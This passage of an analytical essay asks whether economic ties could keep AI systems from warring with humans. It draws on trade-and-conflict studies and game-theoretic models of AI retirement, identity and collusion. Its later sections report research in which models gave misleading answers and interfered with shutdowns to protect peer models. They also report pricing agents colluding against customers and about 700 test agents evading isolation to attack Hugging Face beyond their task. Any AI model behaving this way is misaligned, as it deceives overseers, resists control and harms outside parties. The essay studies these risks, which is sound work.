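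China fits this pattern less well. It has no national elections, and public nationalism pushed its government towards a harder line in the dispute with Japan over the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands. But Kellogg found that after the dispute hurt economic interests in both countries, the two governments used new commitments to economic cooperation to calm it. Trade did not prevent the confrontation, but it gave China's unelected government a reason to limit it.

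For McDonald, the check on a leader comes from the rules of the economy. He distinguishes free trade from a large volume of trade, and this distinction doesn't depend on whether a state is a democracy or a dictatorship. On his account, a dictatorship with low tariffs and many private firms could be peaceful, because the dictator would still face pressure from people with property of their own. A democracy that protected its industries might not be peaceful.

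Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) went further and directly compared the effects of markets and democracy. Once he controlled for economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign-policy interests, democracy no longer explained much of the peace between states. Kellogg lists the study among those that found no substantive effect of trade. If Gartzke is right, elections matter less than Gelpi and Grieco suppose, because investors can move their money out of a dictatorship as easily as out of a democracy. This is encouraging for peace with AI systems only if those systems rely on outside investors.

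### Shares, opinions and votes

Salib and Goldstein's evidence about individuals also depends on domestic politics. It comes from Jha and Shayo's (2019) experiment on Israeli voters, reported in *Valuing Peace*.

In an experiment described in their 2018 manuscript, Jha and Shayo randomly divided 1,345 Jewish Israelis into a group of 1,036 who were offered assets and a control group of 309, about six weeks before the March 2015 election. The assets were worth about $50 or $100. Some tracked Israeli shares and others tracked Palestinian shares, while a smaller group of participants got vouchers to buy shares. Participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings each week and lost that tenth if they entered no decision. They received prices but no political messages.

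The political surveys went out separately, so that participants would not connect them with the shares. Jha and Shayo later asked the 840 people who had accepted the assets what researchers could learn from the study, and only one mentioned the election.

In the control group, 24.8 per cent voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks, and 35.8 per cent voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of them. Among those offered assets, 30.9 per cent voted for the left and 31.2 per cent for the right. When Jha and Shayo adjusted for previous votes and other characteristics, the left gained about 6 percentage points and the right lost about 4, though the second result is less certain. The sample contained about twice the usual proportion of centrist voters, who change their minds more easily. Correcting for this reduced the left's gain to about 4 points and increased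 the right's loss to 5.

Participants do not seem to have voted to protect their shares. About a third of those offered assets had to give up their holdings just before the election, and the effect was at least as strong among them. People who had traded became more willing to make concessions for peace and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy. The change was greater among people who disliked risk. Jha and Shayo found signs of it in voting intentions a year later. Palestinian and Israeli shares had similar effects overall.

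The experiment therefore shows that owning and trading assets can teach people what a conflict costs. Their new opinions can affect war or peace only if they influence the government, which in Israel they do through elections. If 48 per cent of voters favoured talks, a 6-point gain could produce a government that opened them. Under a dictator, the same change of opinion might have no effect.

The study also fits Salib and Goldstein's model badly. In their game, each side keeps the peace because it would otherwise lose its own gains from trade. In the experiment, even people who no longer had anything to lose changed their votes. They had learned something about the economy, whereas a highly capable AI system would probably understand the damage a war would do without owning any shares. The study is better evidence about the human side, where owning shares in companies that trade with AI systems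 might make voters more cautious about attacking those systems.

### July 1914

The First World War is the best-known case against the idea that trade keeps the peace. Britain, France and Germany traded heavily with one another, and many bankers and merchants wanted to stay out of the war. David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, later recalled the governor of the Bank of England telling him that the City of London wholly opposed intervention. Albert Ballin, the head of a Hamburg shipping line, had spent years seeking an understanding between Britain and Germany, and he met British ministers in late July 1914. Neither the German government nor the British government followed their advice.

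Scholars disagree about why. According to Kellogg's summary, Papayoanou argues that Germany lacked the democratic institutions through which economic interests could have influenced its foreign policy. Solingen blames a nationalist coalition that favoured tariffs and armaments. Both explanations fit the view that trade keeps the peace only if it has supporters inside the state. McDonald's distinction also helps explain the case, because Germany traded a great deal while protecting its landowners from foreign grain.

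Gartzke and Lupu give a different answer. The First World War began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had no significant economic ties, and then drew in their allies. Trade between Germany and Britain could not remove the cause of a Balkan quarrel. Carnegie Council's *Waging Peace Through Commerce* reports Gartzke's further argument that France and Germany traded heavily but invested little in each other, and that mutual investment predicts peace better than trade does. He also describes Germany as closer to a military dictatorship than a democracy.

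Germany's constitution cannot be the whole explanation, because it was the same during the Agadir crisis of 1911. If Gartzke, Li and Boehmer are right that the withdrawal of foreign funds helped settle that crisis, economic pressure influenced an emperor whom voters could not remove. The stakes were much higher in 1914, when German leaders thought they might lose their main ally and feared Russia would soon be too strong to fight. The gains from trade may have been large enough to persuade Germany to settle a colonial dispute, but not one that seemed to threaten its survival.

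Britain is a difficult case for the opposite reason. It went to war even though its ministers answered to Parliament and its financiers had excellent access to them. But Britain joined a war that had already begun, after Germany invaded Belgium, so the most its bankers could have done was keep Britain out. On Kellogg's theory, their influence was not enough to prevent the war, because business also had to be powerful in Germany.

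The case shows that trade can fail to prevent a war even when businesses in several countries oppose it. It does not show that trade would have kept the peace if every government had been democratic. The comparison with 1911 is more useful for AI systems because it suggests that economic ties may restrain an unaccountable party in small disputes but fail when that party thinks its existence is at stake, as an AI system that expected to be deleted would.

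### Russia in 2022

In 2021 Russia supplied more than 40 per cent of the gas that the European Union imported. In February 2022 it invaded Ukraine, and it lost most of that market over the next two years. Russian business owners had little say in the decision to invade. President Vladimir Putin met the country's leading business figures on 24 February, after the invasion had begun. A week later the board of Lukoil, a large private oil company, called for an early end to the fighting, with no visible effect.

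Ito argues that authoritarian governments have little reason to listen to citizens or firms who object to a war, because nobody can vote them out. Russia also had income from oil and gas, which Kellogg argues frees a government from depending on its taxpayers. Kellogg's 2017 study already cited Russia's wars in Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 as examples of aggression by oil states.

Russia invaded Ukraine, but its largest energy customers were in the European Union, and it did not attack them. Trade with Germany gives Russia a reason not to fight Germany, but it restrains Russia from attacking Ukraine only if Russia expects Germany to stop buying in response. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Europe imposed sanctions but kept buying Russian gas, so the Kremlin had some reason to expect the same again. In Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's model, trade with third countries even makes war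 with a neighbour more likely.

Europe's dependence on Russian gas may also have worked in Russia's favour. CSIS treats it as an example of the vulnerability that critics of trade have long warned about. If the Russian government expected its customers to fear losing their fuel, it could have concluded that they would do little for Ukraine, and the trade would then have restrained Europe more than Russia.

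The way researchers classify Russia matters too. Ito classifies it as a hybrid state from about 2012 because it still holds elections, although he says this is debatable given how Putin treats his opponents. His data end in 2014, so they do not cover the invasion. The invasion shows that a ruler can go to war when the foreseeable losses fall largely on other people. But one war cannot show that trade never restrains autocrats, especially since nobody can observe the wars they decided not to fight.

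### Future trade and growing dependence

The political scientist Dale Copeland explains such cases without referring to domestic politics. He argued in 1996 that leaders care more about the trade they expect than about the trade they have. A state that depends on imports will keep the peace if it expects to go on buying them. If it expects to lose access, peace is worth less to it, and it may fight to secure what it needs. Copeland applied this to Germany before both world wars. On his account, high trade in 1914 did not guarantee peace, because German leaders feared that rival powers would shut them out of markets and raw materials.

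If this is correct, 1914 is not evidence against the claim that the opportunity cost of war deters leaders from fighting. The relevant cost was the future trade Germany expected to lose by going to war, and German leaders may have thought it was small. But this reply depends on expectations, which are hard to observe. Historians can easily find worried remarks about trade in the archives after a war has started, so a theory that relies on such remarks also needs to show that leaders who kept the peace were more confident about future trade.

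Benson, Smith and Dong (2024), in *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War*, describe a second danger. In their model, two states trade and bargain repeatedly over a disputed policy. The longer they trade, the more it may cost them to find other partners, and each can use the other's dependence to demand concessions. The states always settle peacefully if dependence is stable and nothing outside threatens the trade. But a state that expects to become much more dependent may fight now, before its partner gains that advantage.

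As a simplified example, suppose two states divide 100 each year for five years. A war today would settle the division for all five years and give each state 40 a year, or 200 in total. Trade is worth 5 a year to each. After the first year, the weaker state will be so dependent that it would have to accept 10 a year instead of fighting. Even if its rival gave it the whole 100 in the first year, the weaker state would get only 165 from peace: 100 in the first year, 40 over the next four, and 25 from trade. It therefore does better to fight at once, although both states would be better off if the rival could promise not to use its future leverage.

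Benson and colleagues think such wars are rare. If the two states in the example stopped trading, neither would become more dependent, and they could agree on a division that gave each more than 40. Copeland treats cutting off trade as a possible cause of war, whereas in this model it can preserve peace. Japan's attack on several countries in Southeast Asia in 1941 shows how hard it can be to tell whether growing dependence or a cutoff of trade led to a war. Benson and colleagues attribute the attack to concern about deepening dependence on those countries for raw materials. But the United States had also cut off Japan's oil that summer, which fits Copeland's account.

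Neither theory relies on exporters or voters, because both treat the state as a single actor. They therefore apply more easily to AI systems than Gelpi and Grieco's theory does, but in both, peace depends on how each side expects the relationship to develop. An AI system that expected human labour to lose its value would see little future trade to protect. Humans who expected to become unable to manage without AI systems might want a confrontation before that happened.

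### Rulers who still need supporters

Every dictator needs generals, police chiefs and officials who could remove him, and some of them may own firms that trade abroad. If trade restrains dictators, it may do so through these people, and not because a dictator weighs the losses of the whole country. Evidence that trade keeps dictatorships peaceful would therefore not prove that it can do so without domestic politics. Researchers can compare states whose leaders answer to many people with states whose leaders answer to few, but they have no data on a state whose leader answers to nobody.

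The opposite result would be just as hard to apply to AI systems. Trade may fail to restrain a dictator because most of the loss falls on others, which is the problem of political bias. A unitary AI system has no voters either, but it bears the whole loss, so trade might restrain it even if Gelpi and Grieco are right about autocracies.

A better comparison would be a ruler who had little to fear from his supporters but personally owned the country's export firms, and so would bear much of the loss from a war. Oil states come fairly close, because their export income goes largely to the government. Kellogg found that trade did not make them more peaceful. But oil is easy to sell to another buyer, and a war may even raise its price, so the ruler may lose much less by fighting than the volume of trade suggests.

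## Is an AI system a lasting party with borders, as a state is?

If an oil-exporting state keeps the peace this year, its ruler can expect to have the same country, the same oil fields and mostly the same customers next year. Studies of trade and conflict assume this continuity. They count France in 1950 and France in 1985 as one party, although France replaced its constitution in 1958.

The Montevideo Convention of 1933 defines a state by a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Each of these makes a state easier to trade with and makes accidental war with it less likely. Its population cannot double in a week, so rivals can estimate its strength. Its borders make it clear when a foreign army has entered its territory. Its government commands one army and signs treaties that bind the whole country, even after the signatories leave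 office. When a state disappears, another may take on its commitments. Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat on the UN Security Council and later its foreign debts.

States are often divided at home but act as one abroad. A million copies of one AI model, by contrast, might have identical goals but work for different customers on servers in different countries, with no copy authorized to sign agreements for the rest.

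Promises would be hard to police if an AI system ran as many copies. Suppose a thousand copies each promise not to break into other companies' computers, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of doing it anyway. Humans would see about one break-in a year. If they treated the copies as one party and stopped trading after the first offence, trade would last about a year. If they punished only the offender, they would go on trading with 999 copies that were just as likely to offend. When a soldier fires across a border, his government can arrest him, which helps to show that the state itself still wants peace.

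### Which part of an AI system is the party?

Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah, all growing from one root system. If someone cuts down a trunk, the others survive, so each trunk is in one sense an individual, but the whole grove is also a single organism. In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit (2025) argues that individuality in AI systems is often closer to this than to individuality in people. He describes several things people might mean by "an AI", which would last for very different lengths of time.

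| If the party is | It ends when | When a new model comes out |
|---|---|---|
| one conversation | the conversation stops | it has probably ended already |
| one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | the company deletes or retrains it | it may stay in use, go into storage or disappear |
| a model family | the company abandons the line | it continues |
| a character, such as Claude | no model reproduces it | it continues if the new model learns to behave the same way |
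| all AI systems together | people stop running AI | it continues |

Kulveit warns that game theory's predictions depend heavily on how one identifies the players. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fight each other. A real fight is hard to have, because whatever controls one hand knows too much about the other. In Salib and Goldstein's game, "AIs" are a single player that collects the gains from every future round. If the player were one conversation, it would collect almost none of those gains.

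Copying and editing make it even harder to say what counts as one AI system. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that people can edit, copy and merge the record of a conversation, then continue it with a different model. If a copy agreed to do a year's work and its customer continued the conversation on another company's model, it would be unclear which system owed the work. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) raises a similar question. A hospital's variant of a model might have new goals but still be bound by the contracts that the original signed.

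Running on the same model also does not guarantee a shared interest. A player in a game is whatever has its own payoff, so the boundaries between players depend on how developers assign rewards in training. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes how developers could train Claude and GPT with one joint reward, as if they were a single player, or give separate rewards to parts of one model.

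AI systems might also have their own views about where they begin and end. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper, argues that a system's model of itself affects its behaviour. *Literature Review*, a summary of the paper, reports that changing what a model counts as itself can alter its tendency to act harmfully as much as changing its goals can. For *Models Differ in Identity Propensities*, researchers assigned a model an identity in its standing instructions and asked it to rate possible replacements for that identity. A follow-up, *Incoherent AI Identities Can Also Be Stable*, found that models may prefer to keep even a self-contradictory identity, though newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed this less strongly.

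Developers may therefore have some influence over how long a system expects to last. A system that identified with its whole model family might not regard an upgrade as its own end. But ratings in a test are weak evidence of what a capable system would do if it actually faced replacement, and an identity that comes from instructions might change with new instructions.

Salib thinks the law need not settle what an AI really is. When Filan asked him how to tell one AI from another, he proposed choosing the unit that keeps costs low, including the costs of tracking a copy of the weights and of conflicts within the unit. The law once gave property rights to households and left the father in charge. It also holds people to contracts they signed years ago, even if they now want different things. Salib would group systems whose preferences largely agree, and Filan suggested that they should also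 be able to communicate, so that none has to honour contracts it knows nothing about. The legal identity could attach to something other than the weights, such as an account with a cloud provider.

Treating successive models as one legal party would settle who owes what, but that party might not be the one that decides whether to fight. A court can make next year's model pay this year's model's debts. But trade restrains this year's model only if it cares about next year's income.

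### Counting the rounds

The length of the relationship matters because each round of trade in Salib and Goldstein's game is worth only 3, while a lone attack is worth 5,000. Suppose that after each round there is a probability d of another. Trade is then worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

Trade is worth more than 5,000 in total only if d, the chance that another round follows each one, is above 0.9994. The expected number of rounds is 1 / (1 − d), which at that threshold is 1,667, the figure Salib and Goldstein give. If d is 0.99, the expected number is 100, and trade is worth only 300.

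The claim that discounting only adds rounds is even harder to defend when trade might also end. Suppose a party values each round 0.03 per cent less than the one before, and trade has a 0.04 per cent chance of ending after each round. Trade would be worth 10,000 with discounting alone and 7,500 with the risk of ending alone. With both, it is worth only about 4,300, and attacking becomes the better choice.

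Current AI models do not stay in service for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and plans to remove it from ChatGPT on 14 October, 174 days later. If a round lasted a day and the model's trade ended when it left ChatGPT, its expected earnings from trade would be 522, about a tenth of what it could gain by attacking. If a round lasted an hour, they would be 12,528. Trading and attacking would yield the same amount if a round lasted about two and a half hours.

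Shorter rounds help only if each is still worth 3. If a day's trade is worth 3 in total, dividing it into 24 contracts makes each worth 0.125 and leaves the total unchanged. Copies of a model could raise the total because they can work at the same time. A model whose copies completed a hundred contracts a day between them, each worth 3, would earn more than 5,000 in 17 days.

Since the game's numbers are only illustrative, it may be more useful to measure the prize in years of trade. If winning a war were worth as much as ten years of trade, a system that expected to last 174 days would have little reason to avoid war. Ten years is about the combined service life of 21 such models, used one after another.

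An announced retirement date makes the problem worse. With hourly rounds, a model that knew its trade would end after 174 days would at first gain more from peace than from attacking. About ten weeks before the end, the value of its remaining trade would fall below 5,000, and it would gain more by attacking. If humans could foresee this, they would have a reason to strike first. A model that always had a good chance of continuing would never reach that point.

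After GPT-5.5 leaves ChatGPT, it will still be available through the API, the service through which developers build a model into their own software, so it will lose only some of its market. A retired model could also be stored. Salib mentioned in the interview that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked of keeping GPT-4 on a hard drive for future historians. A stored model earns nothing, but someone could run it again, and a system that expected this might still care about later trade. No state has had a comparable prospect of being shut down for ten years and then trading again.

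### When a successor counts as the same party

A model might also care about trade after its retirement if its successor had similar goals. Suppose each model lasts 174 daily rounds, and the first model values its successor's gains at a fraction s of its own, the next model's at s², and so on. Trade is then worth 522 / (1 − s) to the first model, which exceeds 5,000 only if s is at least about 0.9. If the model valued its successor's gains at 80 per cent of its own, trade would be worth 2,610, and it would do better to attack.

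Salib and Goldstein worry about AI systems whose goals a company wants to change. Successive models from one company may well resemble each other, because the company trains them in similar ways, but a system replaced because of its goals should expect its successor to have different ones. Retraining has the same effect, even if the name, customers and legal identity stay the same.

In the interview, Filan observed that AIs would have a kind of shelf life if companies kept developing better ones. Salib replied that this might be handled by a bargain in which the first AI with rights promised not to improve itself rapidly and humans promised not to keep building more capable rivals. He said he had not thought the idea through. Such a bargain would make trade with that AI last longer, but AI companies would have to give up much of their business.

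Filan also suggested that a company could leave a finished model unchanged and continue training a copy. The original would keep its goals and could go on trading. Salib thought this could put several versions on the market at once, and that newer models might then be a greater threat to the older ones than humans were, because the models would compete for the same resources. The arrangement would raise the chance of another round but probably reduce the gain from each one. If competition cut the older model's gain from 3 to 1, it would need to expect 5,000 more rounds instead of 1,667.

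### Limits on war that depend on cities and borders

The lack of borders could also make a war harder to contain. States that go to war often limit it, as the United States and China did by confining their fighting to Korea. Goldstein describes this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better to limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

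Schelling argued that people reach this kind of confidence through focal points, solutions that stand out enough that each side expects the other to choose them. If several people are offered a prize for all picking the same positive number without conferring, they tend to pick 1. In war, a shoreline can be a focal point. An army that stops at the water's edge has clearly accepted a limit, while one that stops halfway across an island may only have paused. The distinctions between soldiers and civilians, and between nuclear and conventional weapons, are also easy for both sides to recognise.

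Many of these limits work because each side has something similar to lose. One country spares another's cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein thinks AIs might have nothing equivalent to offer. They might have no civilians, since a system that does accounts could later join a cyberattack. Their data centres may be inside human cities, where humans could not destroy them without killing their own people. Distance also protects states, because armies weaken as they move away from home, but it would do little to separate humans from software.

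Goldstein proposes giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, to create a border that both sides would recognise. He also suggests separating civilian from military AIs and giving some AIs physical bodies. In 1955, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that states publish "price lists" for acts of war. Humans might likewise announce, for example, that AIs would lose a particular cluster of computers if they attacked a particular city.

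A territory would be useful as a hostage only if AIs minded losing it, and Goldstein says they may not care much about land. Humans could make it more valuable to them by putting chips and power stations there. But this would bring AIs closer to self-sufficiency, so they would have less need to trade and a better chance of winning a war. Goldstein makes a similar point about the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. A deal over such land changes the balance of power it was based on.

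An AI system could also keep copies of itself outside its territory, and humans could not easily prove that it had none. A country cannot back up its people, so an enemy that threatens its cities threatens something it cannot replace. The same problem affects Szilard's price list, because a data centre with a backup elsewhere is worth much less to AIs than a city is to humans.

A lack of focal points does not necessarily make war more likely to start, however. In the bargaining model, a more destructive war leaves more room for a peaceful deal. On Goldstein's numbers, each side would want at least 0.4 to stay at peace if both expected a limited war, but would accept anything above 0.1 if both expected total war. The lack of limits might therefore deter war by making it more destructive. This deterrent would do little if one side expected to win before the other could respond, or if war could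 begin by mistake.

### Traders without a territory

Companies and merchant diasporas show that a party can trade peacefully for a long time without having borders. A company's staff, directors and owners may all change while its contracts stay in force. The law creates the company by registering a name, recording who can sign and keeping its assets separate from those of its owners. An AI system could have a similar legal identity, with a new model taking over the account much as a new manager takes over a branch.

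A manager who will retire in six months may neglect the company's future, so some companies pay managers partly in shares, whose price depends on how investors expect the company to do after the manager leaves. Something similar might work for an AI system whose goals did not require its own survival. If it wanted forests to grow, for example, it could leave its savings to a trust that planted trees. It would then have a reason to protect property rights and the courts even in its last week. Courts already enforce trusts set up by people who have since died, but the AI system would have to believe that humans would keep honouring its trust after they had deleted the system.

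Merchant diasporas can rely on group membership instead of land. Salib and Goldstein cite Avner Greif's 1993 study of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and employed agents in distant ports. An agent who cheated one merchant risked losing work from the others, so a good name was worth more than the proceeds of a single fraud. This depended on merchants knowing whom they were dealing with. An AI agent that could cheat under one name and return as a fresh copy under another would risk much less. This is a practical reason to give AI systems identities they cannot easily discard.

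Merchant diasporas, like modern corporations, have usually lived under states they could not defeat, and this may explain their peaceful record as much as trade does. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, had shareholders, a legal identity and a lasting interest in trade with Bengal. By the middle of the eighteenth century it also had its own army, and no court in Bengal could control it. It defeated Bengal's ruler in 1757 and later took over the province's taxes. The company had some help from the British state, so the conquest was not entirely private, but it chose to fight even though it had good reason to expect trade to continue.

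## Do AI systems divide by economic stake or act together?

The East India Company could go to war in Bengal because it had its own army. An AI system that needed other AI systems to help it attack humans might be refused by those that depended on trade with humans. How much this protects humans depends on how many systems an attack would require and whether they decide independently.

Suppose ten AI blocs must all join for an attack to succeed, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent, so refusals prevent the attack about 97 per cent of the time. If the blocs share one disposition, so that all refuse or none do, refusals prevent it only 30 per cent of the time.

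Independence is worth less if the attackers can manage without some of the blocs:

| Blocs the attack needs | Prevented if blocs decide independently | Prevented if blocs share one disposition |
|---|---|---|
| all ten | 97% | 30% |
| any eight | 62% | 30% |
| any seven | 35% | 30% |
| any six | 15% | 30% |

When six of the ten blocs are enough for an attack, independence makes humans less safe, because five blocs would have to refuse at once to prevent it, and this rarely happens by chance. Independence also makes humans less safe if any bloc can attack alone. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one attack is 40 per cent with ten independent blocs, compared with 5 per cent with ten that share a disposition. Independence among AI systems therefore protects humans only when an attack needs nearly all of them.

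### Different companies, similar mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so models from different companies may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and a different set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. AI systems may therefore become less independent as they improve.

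Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. With the models, about 20 per cent got none, roughly what five or six firms ranking at random would have produced. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because an applicant without the right skills should fail everywhere, but it shows that firms' separate decisions can be far from independent.

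Models also resemble each other in open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 prompts with no single right answer to more than 70 models. On their similarity scale, answers from different models to the same prompt averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2.

Much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these, so some convergence remained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Neither team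 collected answers from people for comparison. Wenger and Kenett did, in a study cited by Kim and colleagues, and found that models' creative answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

This does not show that AI systems have the same interests. Two models may both compare time to a river while their owners compete for the same customers. Shared mistakes matter more, because a system that depends on trade will oppose a war only if it predicts what it would lose. If every model overestimated the chance of a quick victory, even those with the most to lose might not object.

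Shared mistakes would also make AI auditors less reliable. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Rivals that cooperate against their customers

Pricing experiments address economic stakes more directly, because sellers in the same market are rivals. Each can gain by undercutting the others, but all can gain at their customers' expense by keeping prices high. They may keep prices high without any agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war.

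Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 a round while both keep prices high, 15 in a round when it undercuts the other, and 6 a round once both compete. Let w be how much a seller values the next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping prices high is worth 10 / (1 − w), while undercutting is worth 15 + 6w / (1 − w). A seller therefore gains by undercutting unless w is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. If one seller is less patient than that, it would undercut, and its rival would then have no reason to keep its price high, however patient it is.

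Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this by having language models set prices in a simulated market. They made sellers patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| two impatient models | about 0% |
| two patient models | 22% |
| one patient and one impatient model | 10% |
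| two models, one with less market data | 7% |
| a larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| a patient model and a simpler program that learns by trial and error | 2–8% |
| three patient models | 36% |
| four patient models | 11% |
| five patient models | 3% |

These results mostly support Drexler's argument that AI systems find it harder to collude when they differ. Differences in patience and information both weakened cooperation, and five sellers could not sustain it. Drexler also expected differences in ability to make collusion harder, but they had almost no effect on the final price. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle on a high price.

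The difference in patience is the closest thing in these experiments to a difference in economic stakes, and it roughly halved the price increase. A model that is about to be retired may be an unreliable partner in a conspiracy, but it also has little future trade with humans to protect.

The comparison with a cartel also holds only for attacks that need nearly everyone to take part. A single seller can break up a cartel by cutting its price and attracting the others' customers, but a war may end the same way even if one bloc stays out.

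An AI system that stood to lose from a war with humans might still join other AI systems in one if it expected them to punish it for refusing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments, where pricing agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. The agents' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars, and when prices did fall, they responded in ways that resembled punishment.

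AI agents may also collude even when it does not raise their profits. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes simulated auctions with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight reduced collusion, although sellers under urgent pressure could still keep colluding. Yet sellers often made less profit overall in the sessions where they colluded more. Economic stakes would restrain AI systems only if the systems recognised their interests and acted on them, which these sellers often failed to do. More capable models might do so more reliably.

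### Models that protect other models

AI systems might also side with each other without expecting anything in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports tests of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another model but never asked it to protect that model. All eight still protected others, for example by giving misleading answers or interfering with a shutdown, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They did more for peers that had cooperated with them, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

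According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A model with a general aversion to harm should also be reluctant to attack people, while solidarity could make it help other AIs against people or keep quiet about their plans. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing whether models go equally far to protect a person.

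Both explanations are a problem for the idea that some AI systems could be paid to monitor others. A monitor that protected the systems it was meant to report would be useless, however much it earned. But the models in these tests weren't paid to report honestly, so the tests may not show how a paid monitor would behave. The models also treated cooperative peers better, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that past dealings influence them. If past dealings with people influence them too, a history of trade might make them more protective of humans.

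### Who joined the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but many found a way to communicate through a shared message board. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research later examined the records. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

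Most of the other 500 do not seem to have objected. The 700 made up the vast majority of the agents using the board at the height of the attack, so many of the others were probably absent then. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

Dissent was rare. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided some actions it considered too harmful but remained in the attack. A third asked the group whether it could contact an outside researcher, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it on ethical grounds. Consultation could also be a formality. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead. Between three and six agents considered alerting humans to what others were doing, but none did.

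Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. These findings may contain errors because the investigators relied heavily on AI systems to search the records and could check only part of their work.

The agent that refused could not stop the attack, because hundreds of others could do the same work. The agents' decisions were also unlikely to be independent, because about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

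The incident is weak evidence about economic stakes, because the agents had no incomes, property or customers, and none stood to lose anything if Hugging Face suffered. The agents also had much the same goal. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 wanted information about how the test would score them or access to the scoring system, while only 21 showed an interest in helping their peers. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

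How the agents treated each other is more worrying. Some risked ruining their own results so that others could learn from the attempt, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. People often leave risky collective action to others, which hinders conspiracies as well as protests. AI agents that were more willing to make sacrifices could find it easier to organize either one. The agents still gave some weight to their own interests. Volunteers often had little left to lose, and one agent called off its experiment after deciding that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

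A better experiment would vary stakes and models separately. In a simulated economy, researchers could ask copies of one model to attack a company, after giving half of them an income that would end if the company went out of business, and see whether those copies refused more often than the others. They could then give several different models the same income and compare how often each refused. If refusals depended mainly on income, economic stakes could divide even identical copies. If they depended mainly on the model, giving AI systems different jobs would provide little protection unless the systems also ran on different models.

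### Paying the losers

Even if economic stakes divided AI systems, those that wanted war might compensate those that would lose by it. Suppose an attack needs all ten blocs, and three would gain 40 each while the other seven would lose 10 each. Without compensation, the seven would refuse. If the three could make binding promises, they could give each of the seven 11, or 77 in total, and keep 43 between them, so all ten would gain from the attack.

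With such payments, the blocs would behave like a single actor and attack whenever their total gains exceeded their total losses. They would hold back only if the seven stood to lose more than the 120 the three would gain.

Like the peace treaty that Salib and Goldstein reject, this bargain might have no court left to enforce it. By the end of the war, the three might be strong enough to keep everything. If the three paid in advance, the seven could take the money and refuse to fight.

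But the blocs would still have to deal with each other after the war, and a bloc that cheated its allies might have trouble finding partners later. The pricing experiments suggest that when there are few participants, expected retaliation can support cooperation without a court to enforce it. An agreement among two or three powerful AI systems is therefore more plausible than one among ten.

The losers might also demand too much. The attack leaves a surplus of 50 after covering the seven's losses, and each bloc can claim a large share because the attack cannot happen without it. If each of the seven demanded 20, the total would be 140, more than the three would gain. This problem would be smaller if the attackers needed only some of the seven and could choose those that demanded the least.

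Humans could also make a counter-offer. Since war destroys value, humans would lose more than the AIs as a group would gain, so they could in principle outbid the attackers. If every bloc were essential to the attack, they would need to persuade only one to refuse.

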